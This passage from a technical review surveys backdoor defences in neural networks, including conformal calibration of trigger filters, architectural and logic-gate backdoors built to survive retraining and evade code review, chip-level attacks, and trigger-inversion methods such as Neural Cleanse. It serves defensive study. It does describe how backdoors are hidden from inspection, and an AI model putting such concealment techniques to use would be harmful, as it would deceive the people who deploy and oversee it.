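The conformal guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new clean score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but it fails if a detector is calibrated on daytime photographs and then used on night-time ones. The same problem can affect model scans. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* falsely flagged two clean models, both trained with an unusual learning rate.

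The calibration set must also be free of triggers. Suppose triggered inputs always score higher than clean ones. With 99 calibration scores and a 1% target, the threshold is the largest score, so if the set contains a single triggered input, that input's score becomes the threshold and the detector misses about half of all triggered inputs. With 999 scores, the threshold is the tenth largest, so it would still be a clean score even if the set contained up to nine triggered inputs.

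Even when the scores are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only as an average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that a user with an "unlucky" set may get too many false positives every time they use it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, cite a result by Vladimir Vovk that shows how large the variation is. For independent scores without ties, the real false positive rate of a randomly drawn calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters n + 1 − k and k. For a 1% target this gives:

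| Clean scores | Threshold | Standard deviation of the real rate | One set in 20 has a real rate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest score | 0.99 percentage points | 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th largest | 0.31 percentage points | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th largest | 0.10 percentage points | 1.2% |

With 99 scores, about 37% of calibration sets have a real rate above 1%.

Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, and note that stronger guarantees sometimes cost detections. Xian and colleagues raise the quantile instead, from 1 − a to

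1 − a + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. For δ = 5% and n = 1,000, which is their default sample size, the square root is 0.043. A 1% target would then require a quantile above 100%, so their method falls back on the largest clean score. The formula needs more than 18,000 clean scores before it can support a 1% target.

A direct calculation shows that far fewer clean scores are needed. If the threshold is the largest of n clean scores, the chance that the real false positive rate exceeds 1% is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Setting the threshold at the largest of 1,000 scores is therefore stricter than necessary and gives an average false positive rate of 0.1%. In the bell-curve example, reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the detection rate from 75% to 46%.

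### Accidental matches among many regions

How often a clean image contains an accidental match depends heavily on the pattern's size. Suppose every pixel of a 32-by-32 image is black or white at random, with equal probability. A given 3-by-3 window matches a 3-by-3 pattern with probability 1/2⁹, or 1 in 512. The pattern fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, so the expected number of accidental matches is 900/512, or about 1.76. This holds even though the windows overlap, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. For a checkerboard pattern, roughly four out of five such images contain at least one match.

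A 5-by-5 pattern can sit in 784 positions and matches by chance at each with probability 1/2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.00002. But requiring an exact match is too strict for real triggers, because printing and photography can flip some of their pixels. The last column of this table is based on an assumed 10% chance of a flip for each pixel of a genuine 5-by-5 trigger.

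| Mismatches allowed | Expected accidental matches per image | Genuine triggers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 90% |

Larger images have more accidental matches. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 random pixels has about two million positions for the 5-by-5 pattern, and the expected number of exact matches is 0.06, the same as for the small image with three mismatches allowed. In real images, fences, floor tiles and printed text could match a checkerboard far more often than random pixels do.

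To keep the false positive rate of a whole image at 1%, a defender could correct for the number of windows by allowing each of the 784 windows a rate of 0.01/784, or 1 in 78,400. The conformal rule would then need at least 78,399 clean windows, ideally each from a different image. The correction is also too strict when neighbouring windows have similar scores, because their false alarms tend to occur in the same images.

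Calibrating the maximum is much easier. The defender runs the complete detector on each clean image, records the largest score, and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. The maximum of a new clean image is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded maxima. The number of windows and their overlap affect the calibration images and the new image in the same way, so no correction is needed. Ninety-nine clean images are enough for a 1% target, even if the detector also searches over sizes and angles. Kou and colleagues use this approach, taking the largest effect over four candidate regions of a screen before calibrating the final score.

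### When triggers are rare

For a filter with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, about 9% of alarms are genuine when 10 in 10,000 inputs contain the trigger. When only one in 10,000 does, the filter raises 99 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones per million inputs, so about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would take at least 9,999 clean calibration inputs and would usually lose some detections. If it lost none, there would be about 100 false alarms, and half of all alarms would be genuine. In the bell-curve example, the detection rate falls to 24% at that false positive rate, so only about one alarm in five would be genuine.

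A defender who can put a cost on each kind of error, and who knows both score distributions, can choose the threshold on Λ directly. The total expected cost is lowest when the detector raises an alarm at

Λ(s) ≥ (clean share / triggered share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed trigger)

If one input in 10,000 is triggered and a missed trigger is as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9,999. In the bell-curve example, the threshold is then 4.57, and the filter catches only 6% of triggers. If a missed trigger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 10 and the threshold is 2.27. The filter then catches 77% of triggers and flags 1.2% of clean inputs. The result depends heavily on the share of inputs that are triggered, which a defender can rarely estimate.

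Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values of a batch of inputs and adjusting the cut-off to how many are small. Bates and colleagues prove that it still limits the rate on average with conformal p-values, although these all depend on the same calibration set. The procedure needs a lot of clean data when triggers are rare. Finding one triggered input in a batch of 10,000 while limiting false discoveries to 10% requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less for that input if no other input stands out, which takes at least 99,999 clean scores.

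Pooling evidence from many inputs is riskier. Fisher's combination test merges the p-values of a batch to check whether it contains any outliers. The test assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are not. Bates and colleagues calculate that for large samples, when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 20.5%.

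### False positive rates on held-out data

To calibrate a model scan in the same way, a defender needs clean models instead of clean inputs, and usually has none for the task. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al.) avoids this need by comparing a model's labels with one another. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead trains its own clean models on a small set of clean images. To score a model, it takes one image from each class, adds random noise many times, and records how often the model predicts each class. It then averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as the score. A clean model with four classes scores close to 1/4. A backdoored model tends to assign noisy copies of many images to the attacker's target class, which raises its score.

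The home-made models are trained on little data, so their scores vary widely, and a few very high scores can push the threshold up too far. Xiang and colleagues therefore let the defender discard up to 20% of the calibration scores, starting from the highest, and report that this increases false positives only slightly. But with 100 models and a 5% target, their theoretical bound on the false-positive rate averages 5.9% if the defender discards nothing and 24.8% if they discard 20 scores. Instead of exchangeability, the bound assumes that home-made models tend to score at least as high as properly trained clean ones.

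On four image datasets, the scan falsely flagged 0%, 0%, 6% and 10% of clean models. It detected 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of models with backdoors that responded to small random perturbations. TinyImageNet, a set of varied photographs, had the highest false positive rate and the lowest detection rate.

Lin and colleagues use conformal calibration to find poisoned images in a training set. They train a preliminary model on the suspect data, add noise to each image three times, and score the image by how much the model's output probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the output stable, so a low score suggests poisoning. With 100 clean scores and a 5% target, they flag any image that scores at or below the sixth-lowest clean score. The average false positive rate should be 6/101, or 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

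The measured rates were between 1.2% and 31.2%, depending on the dataset and its class imbalance. The high values are more likely to come from a mismatch between the calibration and training images than from an unlucky calibration set, because under the Beta distribution the chance of a real rate above 20% is about 1 in 50,000. When Lin and colleagues gave the calibration set the same class imbalance as the training set, the highest rate on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was 11.6%, compared with 23.9% in the main test. The model has also trained on the images under inspection but apparently not on the calibration images, which may be a second source of mismatch.

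They also state that the false positive rate for a given calibration set is at most a + 1/(n + 1), or 6.0% here. That bound can only hold for the average rate across calibration sets. By the Beta distribution in their proof, the rate would exceed 6.0% for more than 40% of calibration sets.

Kou and colleagues came closer to their target. Their filter protects agents that operate a phone by reading a screenshot and an instruction and choosing where to tap. It measures how far the model's internal state moves when the instruction changes and when part of the screen is removed. When a trigger has taken control, the state depends less on the instruction or more on one region of the screen. The filter first checks whether the internal state is unusual and runs the full test only if it is, which happens on roughly 5% of clean steps.

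The clean data is split into three sets, one to estimate what is normal, one to set the first check, and one to set the final threshold. No app appears in more than one set. The separation is essential because the internal state consists of 2,048 numbers, which is more than the number of steps in the set used to estimate what is normal. Every step in that set therefore has the same measured distance from normal, so a threshold based on those distances would be meaningless.

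With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of clean test steps across five kinds of backdoor and caught 89.8% to 100% of triggered steps. The worst of the 20 random splits had 7 false alarms in 298 steps, or 2.3%. That is unsurprising with about 300 calibration scores, because the real rate then has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The false-alarm rate was 1.6% to 2.0% in an earlier split, where clean steps came from the same recorded sessions as the agent's training data.

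The false alarms were concentrated on unusual screens. The filter flagged about one in seven of the clean steps that reached the full test, so someone who often uses unusual screens would have a false alarm rate far above 1%. Kou and colleagues also tried a stricter target of 0.5%. Detection fell from 89.8% to 56.9% for a faint image blended over the whole screen, and from 96.2% to 70.2% for an icon at a random position. The threshold at that target depended on only one or two calibration scores, so they claim reliable detection only at 1%.

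## How does a backdoored model recognise its own trigger?

Calibrating a filter on clean inputs limits its false alarms, but it does not ensure that the filter catches every input that activates the backdoor. The model's built-in trigger detector determines which inputs activate the backdoor, and an attacker can use any of these that the filter does not flag.

Suppose again that the trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels and that the filter's threshold is 0.9, so at least 15 of the 16 pixels must be white to raise an alarm. If the built-in detector requires only 12, there are 2,500 black-and-white versions of the square, with 12, 13 or 14 white pixels, that activate the backdoor without an alarm. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.75 would catch these versions but cause more false alarms. If the built-in detector requires all 16 pixels, the filter already catches every square that activates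 the backdoor. Published designs range from built-in detectors that accept one exact arrangement of values to ones that respond to a whole category of objects.

### White pixels times black pixels

The recogniser in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* passes each pixel through a function that rises very steeply with brightness. On a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), a white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey pixel gives 0, and a pixel halfway between those two gives only 0.013. The first version takes the smallest of the nine values in each 3-by-3 area, so the result is large only if all nine pixels are nearly white. White paint or an overexposed sky could therefore activate it by accident.

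Such accidents can disable the backdoor. If the recogniser fires on clean images during training, the network's weights may adjust to cancel its signal. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used a search program to design backdoored architectures, and training removed the backdoors within a few passes through the data, except when the trigger used pixel values that no real image contained. An attacker therefore has a reason to make the recogniser strict so that the backdoor survives training, but this also makes it easier for a filter to cover the inputs that set the recogniser off.

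The improved version computes a second response that is large for black pixels. It averages each response over the 3-by-3 area and multiplies the two averages, so the score is large only if the area contains both white and black pixels. The table uses the first version's published settings for both formulas.

| Region of 3 by 3 pixels | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 224 | 2.3 |
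| Checkerboard, five white and four black | 0.01 | 12,430 |
| Straight edge, six white and three black | 0.01 | 11,190 |
| Faint checkerboard, 0.5p + 0.2 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 |

An average does not depend on where the pixels are, so all 126 arrangements of five white and four black pixels get the same score as the checkerboard, and a straight edge scores almost as high. The recogniser therefore responds to extreme local contrast, not specifically to a checkerboard. A filter that uses normalised cross-correlation would poorly match the set of patterns that the recogniser responds to. It gives the straight edge a score of −0.16, although the edge would probably activate the backdoor, and it gives the faint checkerboard a perfect 1, although the recogniser does not respond to it.

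Few photographs change from pure black to pure white between neighbouring pixels, so the model still works on most clean images. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes gives 10%.

| Type of backdoor | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
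| Checkerboard recogniser (2022) | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| Logic-based detector (2024) | 81.4% | 10.0% |

These results are best cases. For each attack, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 models and chose the one with the largest ratio of clean to triggered accuracy among those with at least 75% clean accuracy. The last row comes from a later test by Langford and colleagues, who also selected the best of 50.

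In the handcrafted attack, which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin introduced in 2021, the attacker directly edits the weights of a trained model. The recognition rule is stored in those weights, so further training can change it. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues continued training road-sign models on a new set of signs, the handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, while the backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly. The checkerboard recogniser kept working. It also survived complete retraining on photographs of celebrities, after which the model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith.

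### Logic operations for any pattern

The 2022 recogniser can find only one kind of pattern. Langford and colleagues describe a detector for any pattern by treating recognition as a logical statement about the input. Their example reads four input values and fires only if they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, one of 16 possible combinations. The detector consists of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to compute any yes-or-no function. In principle, such a detector could check a cryptographic signature, so a filter would have no fixed pattern to store.

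Another of their detectors stores the pattern as constants. Its score starts at 1, and the detector subtracts the largest amount by which any pixel is above the pattern and the largest amount by which any pixel is below it. A region with one pixel 0.1 too bright scores 0.9, even if every other pixel matches exactly. Langford and colleagues point out that raising such a score to a high power turns a weak detector into a nearly perfect one. Raised to the power of 50, a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.005, while an exact match still scores 1.

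A defender who knows the pattern can easily build a filter that catches every input this strict detector responds to, because any filter that tolerates some variation also matches an exact copy. The strictness probably also makes the backdoor unreliable when the trigger is a printed sticker.

Langford and colleagues built 12 types of backdoor around their detectors. All 12 succeeded on 100% of triggered images with no loss of clean accuracy. When they trained models with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical to the last bit, because the detector had no effect on any training image. A user therefore could not have found the backdoor by checking the weights or the accuracy. The backdoors did increase running time, by a median of 5.4%, but a user with no clean version for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

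### A small network that finds an object

DeepPayload, by Li and colleagues, recognises real objects at any position and distance. Its detector is a tiny network with 30,625 weights. Successive layers compute features over larger regions of a 160-by-160-pixel image, from 7 by 7 to 91 by 91 pixels. Global maximum pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature over the whole image and discards its position. The final layers turn these maxima into a probability, and the model gives the attacker's output if the probability is above 0.5.

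DeepPayload's rule resembles D(x), but it takes a separate maximum for each feature, whereas D(x) scores each region as a whole before taking the maximum. The strongest red patch and the strongest triangular corner may therefore come from different parts of the image, so a scene that contains the trigger's parts in the wrong arrangement could in principle activate the backdoor.

Li and colleagues asked 30 people to photograph three kinds of trigger, using objects that the participants provided or made themselves.

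| Trigger | Triggered photos detected | Alarms that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% |

The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the share of all photos, clean and triggered, that the alert-icon detector classified correctly. The published rates imply that it falsely flagged two of 86 clean photos, or 2.3%. When Li and colleagues added the detector to five standard image classifiers, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, which they attribute to false alarms.

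A filter for this backdoor would have to recognise face masks in general, or the letter T in many people's handwriting. A filter that scores inputs by comparing their pixels with one stored picture would miss most examples. A defender who knows what kind of object triggers the backdoor could train a detector for it, but that detector would make different mistakes from the one built into the model. An attacker could then look for photos that only the built-in detector recognises.

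### A neuron and a threshold

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. In the simplest version, one neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the trigger's mask, with weights that agree in sign with the pattern, and ignores the rest of the image. This is a masked correlation, as a filter might use. A tampered circuit in the chip changes the model's answer when the neuron's output exceeds a threshold set between its values on clean images and its values on triggered ones.

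A clean image can still activate the backdoor if it resembles the trigger in the right place. In a second version, the backdoor activates only when three neurons in different layers all exceed their thresholds. If each did so on 1% of clean images, independently of the others, all three would do so on one clean image in a million. Neurons in the same network are unlikely to be independent, so the real rate would probably be higher.

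In tests on four image datasets, the one-neuron attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images and the three-neuron attack on 93% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. Without the tampered chip, at most 0.6% of triggered images received the attacker's label. The model file therefore contains the detector but not the part that causes the wrong answer. Trigger inversion has no backdoor behaviour to find in such a file, and the scan by Wang and colleagues flagged none of these models.

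The attack requires a malicious manufacturer of custom chips. Amgain and colleagues exclude ordinary processors and graphics cards, and concede that such attacks on deep-learning chips have not been widely observed.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Data poisoning gives the attacker much less control over the matching rule. The training images contain either the exact trigger or no trigger, so training doesn't penalise the network for responding to similar patterns. If the trigger is a yellow square, a rule that accepts any bright yellow patch fits the training data as well as a rule that accepts only the square. DeepPayload's detector also learned from examples, but these included images with the wrong object pasted in, so it had to learn to distinguish the trigger from other objects.

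A learned rule may therefore be looser than the trigger suggests. Wang and colleagues recovered triggers with different shapes and colours, which is consistent with this, but only tests with altered triggers can measure how loose a particular model's rule is. A loose rule makes F larger and harder to cover with one pattern. It may also help a defender who searches for the trigger, because more inputs would count as a find.

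The rule may also be hard to locate in the network. Amgain and colleagues examined a model backdoored with poisoned data and found no single neuron whose output clearly separated clean images from triggered ones. Gu and colleagues, however, had found groups of neurons in their road-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. The findings may differ because the rule is more concentrated in some networks than in others. A group of neurons can also separate images that none of them can separate alone.

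### Inspecting the architecture

Inspecting a model's architecture can reveal a trigger detector built into it, but not a backdoor from poisoned data, which leaves the architecture unchanged. To survive retraining, a built-in detector's signal needs a path from input to output without weights that training could adjust to cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend rejecting any architecture with such a path. They also suggest using software that calculates the possible range of each component's output and flags components whose range is always the same.

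Langford and colleagues narrow the search further by noting that an attacker who does not know the final weights can build a detector only on values whose meaning does not depend on those weights. These include the raw input, the model's final output, and features from layers that training leaves fixed. A reviewer can trace where the model uses these values and check that nothing alters them on the way to the trainable layers.

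To find out whether people notice such backdoors, Langford and colleagues recruited 11 participants from a university computer science department. In the first part, participants compared pairs of architectures without knowing about the backdoors, and preferred the backdoored one in 12 of 36 comparisons. In the second part, participants knew that backdoors were possible and had two minutes to examine each architecture. They identified the backdoor in 37% of the 30 cases where there was one, and were unsure about half of these identifications. They also suspected harmless components in 10 of the 25 cases where there was no backdoor. Commonly suspected components included code that downloads ready-made weights and code with unexplained numbers.

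The 37% figure is rough. It corresponds to 11 identifications, although the paper's text gives 10, and even if the 30 cases were independent, the true rate could be between about 22% and 55%. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes the participants as professional reviewers, but five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were doctoral candidates. Experts with more time might do much better.

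Detection rates also varied with the backdoor's design. Participants spotted one design in four of five viewings, and another, which used only the model's final output, in one of eight. A third used variable names with foreign letters that look like an ordinary "x", and only one of six viewers found it, even though the code editor displayed a warning.

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the same backdoored code to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 detected only the look-alike letters, which it described as a possible typing error, while Google's Bard found about half of the backdoors when asked simple questions. Both systems are now old, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model could find.

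Banning suspicious operations is not a complete solution, because logic gates can be built from common ones. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate from four common operations, and 7,709 nearly exact ways. They suggest instead banning long chains of operations without trainable weights, with exceptions for known harmless chains. They also recommend examining the compiled graph, which lists the operations the computer carries out. Look-alike names cannot disguise the connections in this graph, and it includes anything a malicious compiler added after the source code was reviewed. However, some viewing tools show only components with trainable weights and would omit most of these backdoors. Large harmless models can also look suspicious, and Langford and colleagues give the object-recognition model YOLOv5 as an example.

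Ordinary security software may not detect a backdoor. Li and colleagues submitted their modified phone apps to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs, and none raised a warning. Dedicated scanners produce warnings, but it is hard to know how many are correct. According to Childress and colleagues, the company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of public models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, some of which were possible backdoors in the architecture. As of their 2025 survey, nobody had publicly shown that any of these suspected backdoors could be activated.

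A defender can also disrupt a built-in detector without finding it. Langford and colleagues placed one small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the pixel values, so the trigger no longer reaches the detector in its original form. This disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, although they describe the protection as partial. The detector is still in the model and could be activated by a different input, which even the attacker may not know. A filter that stores the original trigger would flag inputs that no longer activate the backdoor and could miss the ones that do.

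## Where does the pattern come from when the trigger is unknown?

A defender who does not know the trigger has to estimate it from the suspect model's behaviour, which is called trigger inversion. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, and most later methods build on it.

### A search for the smallest trigger

Suppose a network recognises 43 kinds of road sign. Making a network without a backdoor classify all the other signs as "no entry" would normally require repainting a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor that leads to "no entry", a 4-by-4 sticker is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the attacker's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it is probably much smaller than the smallest change for any other label.

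Neural Cleanse measures this size for one label at a time. For a label y, it looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ Σ m

over the clean images x. Here f is the model, and the expression inside it is the patch formula. The first term, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label y. It is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term adds up the mask and multiplies the sum by λ, the price of covering one pixel.

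Without the second term, the search could simply cover the whole image with a picture of a no-entry sign. If λ is 0.01, the total for that solution is 0.01 + 10.24 on a 32-by-32-pixel image. The total is about 4.6 for the unchanged image and 0.01 + 0.16 for a 4-by-4 sticker that activates a backdoor. The search begins with a rough mask and pattern, calculates how a small change in each value would affect the total, and moves all the values slightly in the direction that lowers it. The defender needs the model's weights for this calculation. Wang and colleagues also adjust λ during the search so that the final trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images.

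Repeating the search for all 1,283 labels of a face-recognition model took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label, and the team estimated up to 17 days for their largest models. They found that the ranking of the labels settles after about ten steps. A quicker version stops there, runs the full search only on the 100 labels with the smallest masks, and adds 100 random labels to measure the normal spread. This version took 1.3 hours and still found the attacker's label.

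### Which label stands out?

Once every label has a mask size s, Neural Cleanse looks for one that is unusually small. It takes the median of the sizes, and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The anomaly index of a label is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The scan flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when mask sizes are normally distributed.

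A model with seven labels might have mask sizes of 14, 70, 76, 80, 84, 90 and 98. The median is 80. The distances from it are 66, 10, 4, 0, 4, 10 and 18, and their median is 10. The first label has an index of 66 / (1.4826 × 10), or 4.5, so the scan flags it. No other label has an index above 1.3. The first label is only 2.3 ordinary standard deviations below the mean, because its small mask size also inflates the standard deviation.

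The six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested all had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. However, the cut-off of 2 is not strict. If mask sizes were normally distributed, 2.3% of labels would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. That would be about 29 of the 1,283 labels in the face-recognition model, close to the 23 falsely flagged in its backdoored version. But no label in the clean version passed the cut-off, so mask sizes evidently do not follow a normal distribution closely, and the defender cannot infer a false positive rate from the index.

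The rule also assumes that most labels have no backdoor. If four of the seven labels in the example had masks of 14, 15, 16 and 17, the median would be 17 and the clean labels would be the unusual ones. In practice the rule can fail even when fewer than half the labels have backdoors. On road signs it became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, and on handwritten digits it still worked with 3 of 10. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a defender who looked at the patterns might have noticed them.

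One run also finds only one trigger per label. The team gave a single label nine triggers, each a white square in a different position. They needed three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it before every square succeeded less than 5% of the time. Finding a backdoor that works only on images from one class takes a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a model that classifies 43 types of road sign.

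### How closely does the pattern resemble the trigger?

The recovered triggers in these tests all worked on more than 97.5% of images. They were smaller than the originals, sometimes by a lot.

| Backdoored model | Pixels in the real trigger | Sum of the recovered mask | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
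| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the first four models, which learned a white square trigger from poisoned data, the recovered pattern was in the right place and looked roughly like the square, although many of its pixels were not white in the colour models. The last two models were attacked with a trigger designed to excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Their recovered patterns appeared in a different part of the image from the original trigger and looked nothing like it.

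A pattern like that is nearly useless for pixel matching. It activates the backdoor, but an attacker's image contains the real trigger, which has different pixels in different places, so the best matching score over all regions could easily be no higher than for a clean photograph. The patterns differ partly because the model may not have learned the exact trigger. The objective adds to the mismatch because it penalizes every pixel in the pattern, so the search drops those the backdoor does not need. It also doesn't reward resemblance to the attacker's trigger, which the defender has not seen.

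A search for an unknown trigger may not have one best answer. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, planted random 2-by-2 triggers in ten road-sign models and ran their own search 50 times on each, from different starting points. The recovered patches usually fell into four to six groups. All worked equally well, but only some looked like the real trigger. The closest patch for each model differed from the real trigger by 0.17 on average (root mean squared error), on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. Two patches of random colours would differ by about 0.41. Harikumar and colleagues call the closest patches almost identical to the originals, which seems an overstatement, and a defender without the original could not tell which of the 50 was closest.

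A defender can keep all the groups as separate patterns, though each extra pattern adds another chance of a false alarm. Alternatively, the defender can match the groups to pictures of real objects, as *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* does.

### A filter that compares neurons

Wang and colleagues avoid pixel matching. Their input filter uses the recovered trigger to find the neurons that the backdoor relies on:

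1. Run clean images through the model with and without the recovered trigger.
2. In the second-to-last layer, select the 1% of neurons whose outputs differ most between the two.
3. For each new input, average the outputs of these neurons.
4. Raise an alarm if the average passes a threshold, which the defender sets on clean inputs.

This works better because different patterns can excite the same neurons. In the road-sign model, the selected neurons' average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the real one. The two triggers' activations were less similar in Trojan Square, where the averages were 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the real one.

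At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the four models trained on poisoned data. When a square of random colours replaced the white square, the filter missed less than 0.01%. For the two Trojan models it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, and far more at lower false positive rates. Even a 5% rate is too high for most uses, because nearly all alarms would be false if triggers were rare.

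Another experiment shows that the recovered trigger can identify only some of the neurons involved in the backdoor. The team disabled 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of Trojan Square, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked on 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also warns that removing a backdoor becomes much less effective when the recovered trigger differs from the original. Retraining the model to give correct labels despite the recovered trigger depended less on a close match, and reduced the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

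### Fewer searches and smaller patterns

Later methods changed what the search looks for. ABS, another scan from 2019, assumes that one compromised neuron can produce the backdoor behaviour while the other neurons in its layer stay inactive. According to *LSP Framework* (2024), ABS can invert two kinds of trigger: a patch described by the usual formula and a photographic filter imitated by a generative network. The single-neuron assumption fails if many neurons each contribute a little to the backdoor, which Harikumar and colleagues consider quite possible.

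Their own method avoids a separate search for each label. The right trigger makes the model assign every image the same label, so the output probabilities should become nearly the same for all images. The search therefore minimises the differences between these outputs, plus a penalty on the mask, without specifying a target label. Scanning ten road-sign models took about 2 hours, compared with more than 9 for Neural Cleanse. The time fell by a smaller factor than the number of searches, which dropped from 43 to one.

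To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the method pastes the recovered trigger onto clean images and calculates the entropy of the predicted labels,

H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

where q_i is the share of images that receive label i. The entropy is 0 if all images get the same label, and 3.32 if ten labels are equally common. If a trigger works on at least 99% of images and there are ten labels, H can be at most

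−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂(0.01 / 9) = 0.1125

which serves as the threshold. On CIFAR-10, 50 clean models scored between 2.55 and 3.32, and 50 backdoored ones scored 0.01 or less. The scan made no errors there or on road signs.

Neural Cleanse did much worse in the same comparison. It too flagged all the backdoored models, but its reported F1 score of 0.68 on road signs implies that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean ones. Some clean models had an anomaly index as high as 23, so a cut-off of 2 that works for one set of networks does not reliably work for another.

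In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues traced another weakness to multiplying m by p. The effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, so the search can get stuck at a poor solution that no small step improves. The search also tends to spread faint changes over much of the image. A mask of 0.05 on 700 pixels receives the same size penalty as a solid patch of 35 pixels, but it is much harder to print on a sticker or recognise in a photograph.

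Their method replaces the mask with two variables per pixel, one that brightens the pixel and one that darkens it. An S-shaped function based on tanh converts each variable into an amount of change. Its flat lower end lets a pixel settle at almost no change, though the search can still change it more if necessary. In one test on a clean CIFAR-10 model, the new method needed 39 pixels to make the model classify 83% of aeroplanes as dogs, while Neural Cleanse needed 725 pixels to reach 66%.

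For eight pairs of classes in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Neural Cleanse changed about half of the 50,176 pixels and succeeded on 42% of images on average. The new method changed between 432 and 822 pixels, succeeded on 62%, and took half the time. Turning the image by 2 degrees or shrinking it to 96% of its size stopped most of the Neural Cleanse triggers from working. These models had no planted backdoor, so the tests measure how well each method searches, not whether it recovers a known trigger.

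The gain for actual scanning was smaller. On 300 models from TrojAI, a public competition in backdoor detection, the new search raised the accuracy of K-arm, a leading scan, by 2 percentage points from close to 90%. A smaller pattern makes the attacker's label stand out more clearly, but it isn't necessarily a better template, because the search shrinks the pattern by leaving out any part of the trigger that the model doesn't need.

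### Searching in feature space

All these searches have trouble with triggers that cannot be written as one fixed pattern, such as a slight warp of the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), apply the patch formula to features instead of pixels. They split the model after its last convolutional layer, so that the first part computes features a from the image and the second part, B, turns them into a label. The search then minimises the cross-entropy between the target label and

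B((1 − m) · a + m · t)

where m now selects features and t holds their values when the trigger is present. The idea is that a trigger that works on any image should push certain features to nearly the same values, whatever else the image contains.

Features, unlike pixels, have no fixed valid range, so many meaningless values of t would satisfy the formula. The method therefore trains an image-editing network at the same time and takes t from the features of its edited images. The edits must be small, the selected features must vary little between edited images, and m may cover only about 5% of the features. The scan flags the model if the result forces the target label more than 80% of the time.

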